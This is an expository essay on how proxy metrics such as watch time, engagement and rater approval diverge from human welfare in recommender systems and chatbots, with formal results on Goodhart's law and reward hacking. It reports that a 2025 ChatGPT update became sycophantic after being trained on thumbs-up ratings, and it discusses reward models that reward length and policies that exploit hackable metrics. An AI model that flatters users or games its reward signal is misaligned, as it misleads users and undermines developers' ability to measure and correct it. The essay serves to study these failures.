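# Narrow metrics for AI systems and how they diverge from human welfare

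## How a measured number becomes an AI system's goal

Companies train AI systems to raise numbers such as clicks, minutes watched, user ratings and test scores. Each of these is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the true objective, which is the thing that matters, whether or not anyone can measure it. The two usually rise together at first, which is why developers chose the metric. Later, a system can keep improving by its metric while it stops helping people or starts to harm them.

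A video service that wants satisfied viewers cannot observe satisfaction, but it can count minutes, so it trains its ranking system to find videos that keep people watching. YouTube made this choice in 2012. Until then, its suggestions had favoured videos that attracted clicks, including many that people opened and abandoned. The company switched to watch time because it reasoned that people watching more "signals to us that they're happier", and it added that longer viewing also created more chances to earn revenue. YouTube later disclosed that views immediately fell by 20%, but it kept the change.

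Minutes were a better proxy than clicks, but YouTube conceded in the later post that "not all watchtime is equal". It therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars in a survey, and it counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in the survey, so another model predicts the ratings they would have given. That prediction is a proxy for a survey answer, which is a proxy for satisfaction.

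Engagement is observable use of a product, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. An approval signal is a user's or rater's immediate verdict, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up. Economists would class engagement as revealed preference, which is what a person seems to want, judging by what they do. This can differ from stated preference, which is what the person says they want when asked.

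### Training target, selection test, business goal

A measured number can become an AI system's goal in several ways. It can be the training target, which the learning algorithm adjusts the system to increase. The company can also use it to choose which finished version to release, usually through an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares the number's average in each group. Or it can be a business goal that managers track each quarter, such as revenue, subscribers or daily users.

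A business goal tends to shape an AI system's training target through a short-run metric, because the goal itself takes too long to measure. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, gathered the working knowledge of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. Their typical problem is to predict how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users in six months, given seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) illustrates the delay with a streaming service that tests an algorithm against 90-day retention while users join over twelve weeks. At a review in month four, the service knows the outcome for only about a third of them. Companies therefore use a short-run number in place of the long-run one, and engineers who must pass the short-run test look for training targets that improve that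 number.

Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, reported that YouTube used the same metrics as targets both in paying staff and in building its recommender. Newer metrics, they reported, also influenced search results, advertising and payments to video makers.

Choosing between versions of a system can push it strongly toward a metric even when no training algorithm uses that metric. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), by Netflix researchers, considers a rule of releasing whichever version shows the highest statistically significant gain on the proxy metric. A company that applies this rule thousands of times is searching for whatever raises the metric, much as a learning algorithm would. Its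 experiments add to the optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for whatever scores highest on its metric.

Short-run metrics are often good stand-ins for long-run ones. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. The exceptions tend to involve content quality. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. A three-week test judged on watch time alone would have led YouTube to reject the change. The long-run outcomes in these comparisons are also business metrics, so the 95% figure is evidence that early engagement predicts later engagement, but it doesn't show whether either one tracks what viewers get out of the service.

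### How a feed ranks posts

A feed starts with far more posts or videos than anyone could see, so ranking happens in stages. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described two: one model picks out candidates, and another puts them in order. Instagram's feed works in a similar way, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, set out its scoring rule. For each of a few hundred candidates, models predict how likely this viewer is to like it, comment on it or share it, and how long the viewer will spend on it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

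score(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + w₃p₃(c) + …

Here c is the candidate post, each p is a predicted form of engagement, and each w is the weight Instagram gives that form. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. X's published ranking code uses the same kind of weighted combination.

The weights strongly affect which posts rank higher. When Twitter, as X then was, published an earlier version in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply that the post's author answered counted for 75 retweets, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of an answered reply. Measured in retweets, its score is 0.05 + 0.075 = 0.125. A second post, with a 2% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of an answered reply, scores 0.01 + 0.375 = 0.385. The second post ranks higher although its predicted number of likes is a fifth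 as large, and its score would be the same whether the replies were friendly or hostile.

*Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a blog digest of the YouTube paper, describes how the system predicts viewing time with weighted logistic regression. The model learns from past occasions on which YouTube showed someone a video. Each click counts in proportion to the seconds watched, and each non-click counts once. The learned odds then come close to the expected viewing time per showing. With invented figures, a video that gets 20 clicks of 300 seconds each in 1,000 showings has learned odds of 6,000/980, or about 6.1, close to its true average of 6 seconds. A clickbait video that gets 60 clicks of 15 seconds each in as many showings has odds of 900/940, or about 1. Ranking by clicks would put the clickbait first, while ranking by expected viewing time puts the other video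 first. *ReAlign* (2026) still follows the same method, with clicks, watch time, likes and shares combined in a weighted sum.

Instagram tunes the weights through live experiments against a few headline business metrics, which is how the business goal enters the formula. Chen and colleagues judged most of their changes on sessions, the number of separate visits, which they consider the best available proxy for daily users and the hardest to inflate by reordering posts. The company does not always choose the option with the most engagement. It shipped one change that raised its measure of interest in posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.63% but reduced time spent in the feed by 0.118%. But a person's satisfaction affects the ranking only to the extent that someone has found a signal for it and given that signal a weight.

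### How a chatbot learns from ratings

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the rest of the training for ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune the base model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training system rates them. An update then makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely and responses like the lower-rated ones less likely.

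People cannot rate every one of those responses, so developers commonly train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings and whose output then serves as the score. In the standard method, raters see two replies, A and B, to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a number r, and training adjusts those numbers to fit the choices under the rule

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

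A one-point gap means the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the chatbot to increase r, which gives full reward for whatever pleased raters by mistake and none for usefulness they failed to notice. One result is sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, including correctness and safety, and tests each candidate model before launch. The last test is a small A/B test that measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Among other changes, an April 2025 update added these ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI launched the update after good A/B results, but began to withdraw it within days because the model had become sycophantic. When the same approval signal helps both to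 train a model and to select it, the test is poorly suited to catching errors introduced in training.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company prefers to know whether users did what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a product that helps them and pay for it. For a chatbot, return visits are a more plausible proxy for helpfulness than minutes of use, but people also return to things out of habit or loneliness.

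### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing on monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a relationship found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers start using it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, discussing audits of British universities in 1997, gave the version most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

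Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that explain why a measure fails. MIRI, the research institute where Garrabrant worked, illustrated them with basketball examples in its announcement, *New paper* (2018).

In the **regressional** case, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scores also picks lucky noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who in MIRI's example is 6′3″. If true quality and noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a video that scores ten points above the mean has a true quality only five points above it on average.

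In the **extremal** case, very high scores occur in conditions where the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, needed leg braces to walk.

The divergence is causal when the metric and the goal are correlated but raising the metric does not advance the goal. Basketball players tend to be tall, for example, but taking up basketball does not make someone taller. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving chatbots. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training a chatbot to score well on that model then produces longer answers that are no better.

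In the **adversarial** case, other people learn what the metric is and manipulate it for their own ends, as when aspiring basketball players lie about their height. Within months of YouTube's 2012 switch, the company was warning video makers who had padded or trimmed their videos to suit the new system.

The four differ in how much damage they do. With the simple noise described above, more selection still brings more of the true objective, but less than the scores indicate. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric can escape this effect, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four to beat, since a careful statistician can discount for it in advance. Both can be right, because the discount corrects the forecast but does not remove the noise. Extremal failure is harder to foresee, because data from ordinary conditions give little sign that the metric will stop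 tracking the objective.

The other three mechanisms can also cause overoptimisation, in which further gains on the proxy metric lower the true objective. Researchers still disagree about how general this danger is, but theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, strongly optimising a metric that omits part of what people value eventually leaves them worse off.

### What the numbers are supposed to stand for

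Judging whether a metric has diverged from welfare requires some idea of what welfare is. Welfare is, broadly, how well a person's life goes, and philosophers have long disagreed about what that consists in. YouTube's post on its recommender offers a test case. Its author, who had spent more than a decade building the system, recalled staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or practising a cooking skill. Suppose an hour of this was pleasant but the author regretted it the next morning.

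Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. They would value the hour by the pleasure it gave, minus the regret and the next day's tiredness. To call it a bad use of time, they would need to show that some available alternative would have felt better overall, and an hour spent studying irregular verbs might not have.

Others identify welfare with the satisfaction of informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. On this view, neither the viewer's pleasure nor the fact that they kept watching settles whether the hour went well. It went badly if the viewer, knowing how the night would go, would have chosen the language lesson. But if they would on reflection have wanted an evening off, the hour went well and the morning's regret was a mistake.

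A third group lists goods, such as knowledge, friendship, health and achievement, that make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. An hour of random clips probably adds little to any of these and means less sleep. An hour spent looking through a close friend's photographs and writing back might add a lot to friendship, even if it was less fun. Critics object that someone has to write the list, and that a company that wrote one would be deciding for its users what is good for them.

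These accounts of welfare require different evidence. A hedonist would want reports of the viewer's mood during the hour and after it. Someone who cares about informed preferences would ask the viewer later, with the facts laid out, whether the time was well spent. YouTube's star ratings are a rough, quick attempt at something similar. Someone who defines welfare by an objective list of goods would look at the viewer's sleep, friendships and learning. Watch time would be sixty minutes whatever this evidence showed. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim. A satisfaction survey can have high construct validity as a measure of satisfaction and much lower validity as a measure of welfare.

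## The case for trusting what users choose

Because welfare is hard to define, a company might look instead at what people do. Economists have long worked this way. On the revealed-preference view, if someone watches a cooking video when they could have closed the app, that choice is better evidence of what they wanted than an outsider's opinion.

Behaviour is also far easier to collect than anything else, and for most users a company has little other evidence of what they want. A service records behaviour for every user on every visit at almost no cost. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Most of the platforms said that at most a few percent of users touch ranking controls, such as a "see less like this" button. Surveys also reach few people, and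 one platform's predictions of survey answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the answers people gave.

Choices also require people to give something up. A person can give a worthy documentary five stars out of politeness, but watching it takes an hour. Several workshop participants complained that they rarely get answers other than four or five on five-point scales.

Another argument is that trusting users' choices shows them respect. The YouTube engineer who regretted watching random videos was judging their own evening. If the engineer had built that judgement into the ranking, it would also have applied to a nurse who wanted an hour of silly videos after a night shift. A system that learns from behaviour can give them different feeds without anyone at the company deciding whose time was better spent.

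When platforms take engagement predictions away, people use the product less. In 2020, some users got a roughly chronological feed, and over three months their time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. A defender of engagement would say these people were getting less of what they wanted. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the normal feeds in these comparisons used many signals besides predicted engagement. And using a platform less is a loss to users only if the extra use was doing them good, which is the point in dispute.

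### Evidence from online shopping

Shopping offers better evidence because researchers can see what people bought and whether they kept it. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) used a large randomised experiment at an online retailer. Some shoppers saw products in a personalised order, while the others all saw the same ranking, based on bestsellers. Personalisation led people to search more and buy more.

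More searching could mean that shoppers kept finding attractive things or that they couldn't find what they wanted. The researchers therefore fitted a model of how people search and choose, and used it to estimate consumer surplus, which is the value buyers get beyond what they pay. They also inferred the retailer's aims from its rankings. The retailer gave some weight to its own profit, but the personalised rankings still raised consumer surplus substantially. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) report in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that the gains were uneven. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that retailers may have reason to serve shoppers well because that keeps them as customers.

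*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a separate experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair that followed 9 million consumers for two years. A shopper in the personalised group who had clicked on blue dining chairs would see blue chairs first on the next visit, while the control group saw bestsellers. Among people shopping for dining chairs, personalisation raised purchases by 2.4% and cut the days spent searching before a purchase by 3.6%. Buyers were also 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. The researchers found no significant difference in the profit Wayfair made from those who bought, although regulators had worried that retailers would use personalisation to push high-margin goods.

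They also report that personalisation cut product returns by 10%. That figure is weaker evidence than the others, because it applies only to shoppers who bought an item the system had personalised to them. The experiment randomly assigned shoppers to see personalised rankings, but they chose whether to buy a recommended item. Those in the personalised group who bought other items returned them about as often as the control group returned theirs.

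Estimating consumer surplus from people's choices assumes that they choose what is good for them. The Donnelly experiment is good evidence that the retailer's interest in profit did not cancel the benefit to shoppers, but it cannot test this assumption. Repeat purchases come closer to testing it, because the buyer has already used the chair. Dining chairs are also a favourable case for the assumption, since at Wayfair the median price was $350, the median gap between visits was eight days, and unhappy buyers could return the chair. Posts in a feed are a less favourable case, since each is free and takes a few seconds, and users cannot recover the time they spend.

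Learning from users' choices can leave them worse off even when those choices are a sound guide to their tastes. In *The Personalization Paradox*, Kaye (2025) studied hotel bookings using data from Expedia, a travel company. Personalised recommendations helped travellers find hotels that suited them but also weakened price competition between hotels. Kaye estimates that once hotels adjusted their prices, consumer surplus fell by the equivalent of 5% of total booking revenue.

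### When impulse does the choosing

The main objection to revealed preference is that people are often divided between impulse and considered judgement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. Similarly, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with Facebook posts the closer the posts come to the limit of what the site allows, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them.

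As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a friend's link takes someone to a feed they had not planned to open. Each post is worth 0.2 to them, but the time it takes would be worth 0.5 spent on something else, so each post leaves them 0.3 worse off. After each post they continue on impulse with probability p, so they see 1/(1 − p) posts on average. At p = 0.5 they see an average of 2 posts and lose 0.6, while at p = 0.9 they see 10 and lose 3. A company that judged the feed by session length would count the increase from 2 posts to 10 as a fivefold improvement.

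The example depends on the friend's link, since a person who foresaw the loss would not have opened the feed. In the full model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users do foresee it. The model has four main variables:

- v is the average value of a post to the user's considered self, for as long as that self still wants more.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the time on something else.
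- q is the probability, after each post, that the considered self still wants more.
- p is the probability that a post appeals to impulse, in which case the user moves on to the next one without stopping to think. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the considered self is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the user has had enough but keeps going on impulse. This adds p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which brings nothing and costs W. Adding the phases gives

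expected posts = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The second line equals v/(1 − q) minus W times the expected number of posts. Moreishness increases the time the user gives up but not the value they receive.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5. The user wants two posts on average and gets 6 units of value from them. The company then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

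| Moreishness (p) | Average posts per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The company sees sessions triple in length and then stop altogether. Past p = 0.8, the user can tell that a visit will leave them worse off, so the considered self, which decides whether to open the app, stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to people, often among the heaviest users, who announce that they are deleting their accounts. They also prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

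An A/B test on session length could not have shown the company that this change would hurt users, because a change that helped them could have produced the same result. Suppose the company had instead kept p at 0 and made its content interesting for longer, raising q from 0.5 to two thirds. Sessions would again have grown from 2 posts to 3, but the user's net value would have risen from 4 to 6, whereas in the table it fell to 3.

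Sessions can also get longer because the content gets worse. Someone who wants to pair their earphones with their phone is best served by one short, clear video. If the service shows them several poor ones instead, they will watch for longer and get less value. In the model, this content has a higher q (it holds interest for longer) and a lower v (each post is worth less to the user). Kleinberg and colleagues proved that whenever the most engaging content differs from the content that serves users best, the most engaging content is either more moreish or holds interest for longer at lower value per post.

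The same model gives conditions under which engagement is a reasonable target. If no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising session length comes close to maximising the user's net value. With W set at 1, p never above α, and v always within β of some typical value v₀, the user loses at most

2β × (expected posts in the best session) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α).

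For α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and a best session of two posts, that comes to about 0.56, against a best possible value of around 4. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. However, a company can see how long people stay but not p, q or v.

The company in this model has no profit motive. It wants only to make users happy and goes wrong because it misreads them, so better intentions alone would not solve the problem. Of the user's two selves, however, Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the person's actual ones, and count the pleasure of acting on impulse only so far as the considered self values it. A hedonist would object that pleasure counts equally whichever self enjoys it, and would want to know how users felt during the second phase before calling it a loss.

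Impulse can affect which item a person picks, as well as when they stop. Uğurel and Yabe credit Anwar and Hardt with a formal model that separates what tempts users from what serves their long-term interests. In that model, a recommender can exploit the gap by steering people toward options that engage them but leave them dissatisfied. Someone who means to watch a lecture and sees a celebrity quarrel beside it may click on the quarrel every time, and the data will show a steady preference for quarrels. To investigate how often real feeds do this, researchers who audited Twitter's feed asked people about individual tweets.

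### Data that the system helped to create

Behavioural data would have another weakness even if nobody acted on impulse. People can only choose from what they are shown, and the system selects what to show them based on earlier choices. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes this as a loop from behaviour to data to algorithm to exposure and back to behaviour. Small early differences can grow with each cycle.

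For example, suppose two songs are equally good, and seven in ten listeners play whichever is at the top of the page. After 1,000 listeners, the song that happens to start at the top will have about 700 plays and the other will have 300. A system that measures taste by plays will rate the first song more than twice as high and keep it at the top.

The MusicLab experiment tested something like this with real listeners, who evaluated songs by unknown artists ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs dominated, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site. Lerman reports that a song's quality, as measured in a control group, poorly predicted its popularity. MusicLab did not personalise its rankings, so it is better evidence about popularity lists than about modern feeds. But modern feeds also learn from clicks that their own ordering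 influenced.

A company can show a small share of users posts in random order and learn from what they choose, though those users get a worse feed. This removes the advantage of being at the top but does not correct the other distortions. Lerman argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered ones, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns mostly about quick reactions. A small fraction of users also often accounts for most engagement, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so the data can describe heavy users much better than everyone else.

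A choice that takes more effort doesn't always carry better information, either. Uğurel and Yabe describe someone who follows a recommendation to a highly rated restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and leaves wishing they had gone to a nearby café. They learn that the trip was a mistake only after making it. If the system counts visits, theirs makes the restaurant look a little more popular to the next person.

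### Whether return visits correct for impulse

Defenders of behavioural metrics respond to the argument from impulse by saying that companies should measure long-run retention instead. A person may scroll for an hour without thinking, but whether they come back next month or next year is more likely to reflect a judgement about whether the product is worth having. A company that aims for long-run retention would then have to make a product that users judge worth having.

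In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the considered self decides whether to visit, which gives this reply some support. Suppose people differ in how much their time is worth. In the example above, a user with nothing better to do will put up with a very moreish feed, but one whose time is worth 1.5 per post will leave once the average session passes four posts, when p reaches two thirds. The company would then see fewer users but longer sessions among those who remained. Kleinberg and colleagues regard that combination as a sign that the content works like junk food.

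In an experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality adjustments, most importantly those that demoted clickbait and pages built to carry adverts. After one month these users were more active than others by most measures, and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. People seem to have tired of the content that first drew them in, as they seem to have done with the tabloid-style videos that YouTube demoted, and a company that waited long enough could see this in their behaviour.

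The waiting is a serious practical obstacle. Even companies' longer comparisons typically cover six to twelve months, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and might have missed a reversal that Facebook reported at two years. Working out which short-run signals predict retention is also hard. Experiments must be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations of weights. In ordinary usage data, people who comment a lot differ from those who don't in ways that are difficult to control for. Workshop participants did agree, as a rule of thumb, that actions that take effort or show intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to predict retention better than passive ones.

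Retention also works as a corrective only if people choose to visit and know what to expect. A link in a friend's message can put someone in front of a feed before they have decided to visit, as in the simplified session earlier. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss this case and suggest that a company treat heavy traffic from such links as a warning sign. People may also underestimate how long they will stay. Someone who opens an app each evening for "five minutes" and stays for an hour will look like a loyal user for as long as they keep making the same mistake.

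A user who returns has shown only that the visit seemed better than the alternatives. In the table, the person who views six posts a visit at p = 0.8 has not left, but they gain nothing by staying. A company that targets total time spent will try to keep them at that point. Targeting the number of people who choose to return would be better, because it would give the company more reason to keep users who have the most valuable things to do elsewhere. The company would still have little reason to improve the service for people who would return anyway.

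## The case that any incomplete metric fails under strong optimisation

Clicks and return visits can mislead a company about what its users want. Several theorists argue that even if a company could perfectly measure some of the things its users care about, maximising those measurements could still do great harm, because they would leave out other things people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gave this argument a mathematical form that later work has built on.

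### A model with limited resources

In the model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. A utility function combines all L attributes into one number, the true objective. The metric covers only J of them, where J is less than L, and it rises whenever one of those J rises. Each attribute has a minimum value. Resources such as time, money or screen space are limited, and increasing any attribute always uses more of them. An AI system changes the world step by step until the metric is as high as possible.

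If this process settles at some state, every attribute the metric omits is at its floor there (Theorem 1). Suppose the system has settled while content diversity, which the metric omits, is still above its floor. Cutting diversity slightly would leave the metric unchanged and free some resources, which the system could spend on a measured attribute to raise the metric. So the system had not reached the highest score. The same reasoning applies to every omitted attribute, and it doesn't depend on how the system searches.

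This does not show that people end up worse off, since they might gain more from the measured attributes than they lose on the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example in which people do end up worse off. A recommendation service has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the budget limits the sum of their squares to 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the metric. Suppose each attribute has a floor of 0 and the service starts with a chronological feed that is diverse and good for the community but earns little.

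| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Metric | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Every row uses the whole budget. At first, a small cut in diversity allows a large gain in revenue. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of budget, while cutting diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13. Near the end, a large cut in diversity allows very little extra revenue, but the system keeps cutting because diversity doesn't count toward its score. There is no less harmful way to raise the metric, since each row already shows the highest utility the budget allows at that value.

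The final loss is modest, from 16 to 14.1. With this budget, pushing diversity below its floor would use up resources instead of freeing them, because squares grow again below 0.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss can be as large as you like. For every level of utility u, however low, the set of states that are within the budget and have utility of at least u must be compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Changing the world far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that either exceeds the budget or has utility below u.

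Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if every incomplete metric is potentially ruinous. This means that, for any utility level u and any attribute the metric omits, maximising the metric brings utility down to u or below if that attribute's lowest possible value is low enough.

The proof extends the earlier argument. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest score on the metric. From that state, the system can reduce the omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute, which raises the score. The new state scores higher than any feasible state with utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. A system that gets close enough to the maximum score therefore ends up with utility below u.

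Diminishing returns are the natural source of compactness. If each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes, trades that were worthwhile at first eventually become ruinous.

A small example has two attributes, x and y, both of which can be negative. Utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), the budget requires x + y ≤ 0, and the metric is x alone. Once the system has used the whole budget, y = −x. As the metric increases, utility rises from −3.1 at x = −1 to −2 at x = 0, then falls to −20.1 at x = 3 and about −22,000 at x = 10. The example meets the compactness condition. For instance, utility of at least −20 requires both x and y to be above about −3, and the budget then keeps both below about 3.

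This result depends on how low y can fall. If y could not fall below −0.5, the system would have to stop at x = 0.5, where utility is −2.3. Someone who started at x = −1 would end up better off.

### Harm without unlimited loss

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition to add. It is too weak in one respect, because it guarantees harm only if floors are low enough, and they may not be. For example, a recommendation service that started with 3 of each attribute would have a utility of 12, and maximising the metric would raise that to 14.1. Compactness is also too strong, because it requires that utility can fall without limit. This rules out any view on which there is a worst possible outcome, although a metric could plainly do harm on such a view too.

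Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires at least one omitted attribute to be above its floor in every state where utility is as high as the budget allows. By Theorem 1, maximising the metric leaves all the omitted attributes at their floors, so it cannot produce the best outcome when Minimal Balance holds. The recommendation service meets this condition because its best state has 5 of every attribute. However, the outcome of maximising the metric could still be much better than the present.

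The Actual Balance condition supports a stronger conclusion, that maximising the metric must leave things worse than they are today. The condition holds if some attribute the metric omits is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department may gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of publications makes up for flooding journals with variations on one trivial paper. Actual Balance requires only that people can rank outcomes as better or worse, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone can put a number on welfare.

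Much of the argument depends on Actual Balance, and whether that condition holds is a factual question about each omitted attribute. A feed with no regard for its users' well-being would plausibly be worse than today's, whatever else it offered. The same claim about content diversity is less obvious. Actual Balance is also sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the table, a service with well-being at 0 could still reach 5.8 on each of the other three attributes, for a total of 17.3, which beats the starting 16. So the condition fails for well-being and, by the same calculation, for diversity, but optimising the metric still does harm because it drives both to 0 together.

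Neth also notes that Theorem 1 requires the metric to rise with the things it measures but doesn't require people to value those things. The theorem therefore covers a metric such as minutes watched, which nobody wants for its own sake.

### Complete metrics with the wrong weights

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that adding the missing attributes to a metric does not guarantee a good outcome, because the metric can still trade attributes off at the wrong rates. They prove that, for any state where no attribute can rise without another falling, some metric that rewards every attribute people care about has its maximum at that state. If people would hate one of those states, maximising the corresponding metric would lead to it.

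Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and aims to increase both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. A metric that rises with both can still be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. The recommendation service has a milder version of this problem. If its metric counted all four attributes but gave diversity and well-being a tenth of the weight of the other two, those two would end at about 0.7 each and the others at about 7.0 each. Utility would be 15.5, still below the 16 it started with. Feeds that rank posts by a weighted sum have the same problem, since adding a well-being signal helps only if its weight is large enough.

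A metric can also match human judgement in almost every case but fail in the cases that matter most. In another of their examples, an AI system controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. The metric agrees exactly with human judgement on three settings but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. An inspector who checked only the other three would find no fault, and each added switch doubles the number of settings to check.

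Cross and colleagues prove that bad metrics exist, but acknowledge that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one. They expect most natural metrics that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Their results are stronger evidence that passing such a test does not guarantee alignment than that disaster is likely.

### Whether every gain in the metric is safe

A developer who doesn't intend to reach the maximum might instead want assurance that raising the metric will never make things worse along the way. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a metric unhackable if it gives this assurance. A metric is hackable if one policy (a way for the system to behave) scores higher on it than another policy but is worse by the true objective.

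They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable to its owner. A metric that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms. A metric that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Although it ignores the kitchen, a choice of rooms that scores higher is never worse for the owner.

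That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic one day in ten scores 0.1 on the two-room metric and is worth 0.1 to the owner. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day scores 0 but is worth 1, so the metric ranks the nearly idle robot above the useful one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When a system can choose any policy, including random ones, a metric is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two rates every policy the same. A policy's expected score is a weighted sum of how often it leads to each situation, so the metric and the true objective slope steadily across the space of possible policies, like two tilted planes. Unless the planes slope the same way or one is flat, there is some direction in which one rises while the other falls. The result still holds if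 the system considers only policies that score close to the metric's maximum. It does not hold for a finite list of options, such as the robot's choice between cleaning a room and leaving it, because an unhackable metric that differs from the true objective always exists for such a list.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward models are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports this less strongly than it may seem to, because a single reversal makes a metric hackable, however small or improbable. They admit that the definition is arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot's metric would count as hackable if the robot could in principle abandon the dishes and solve climate change, but nobody needs to worry that it will find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

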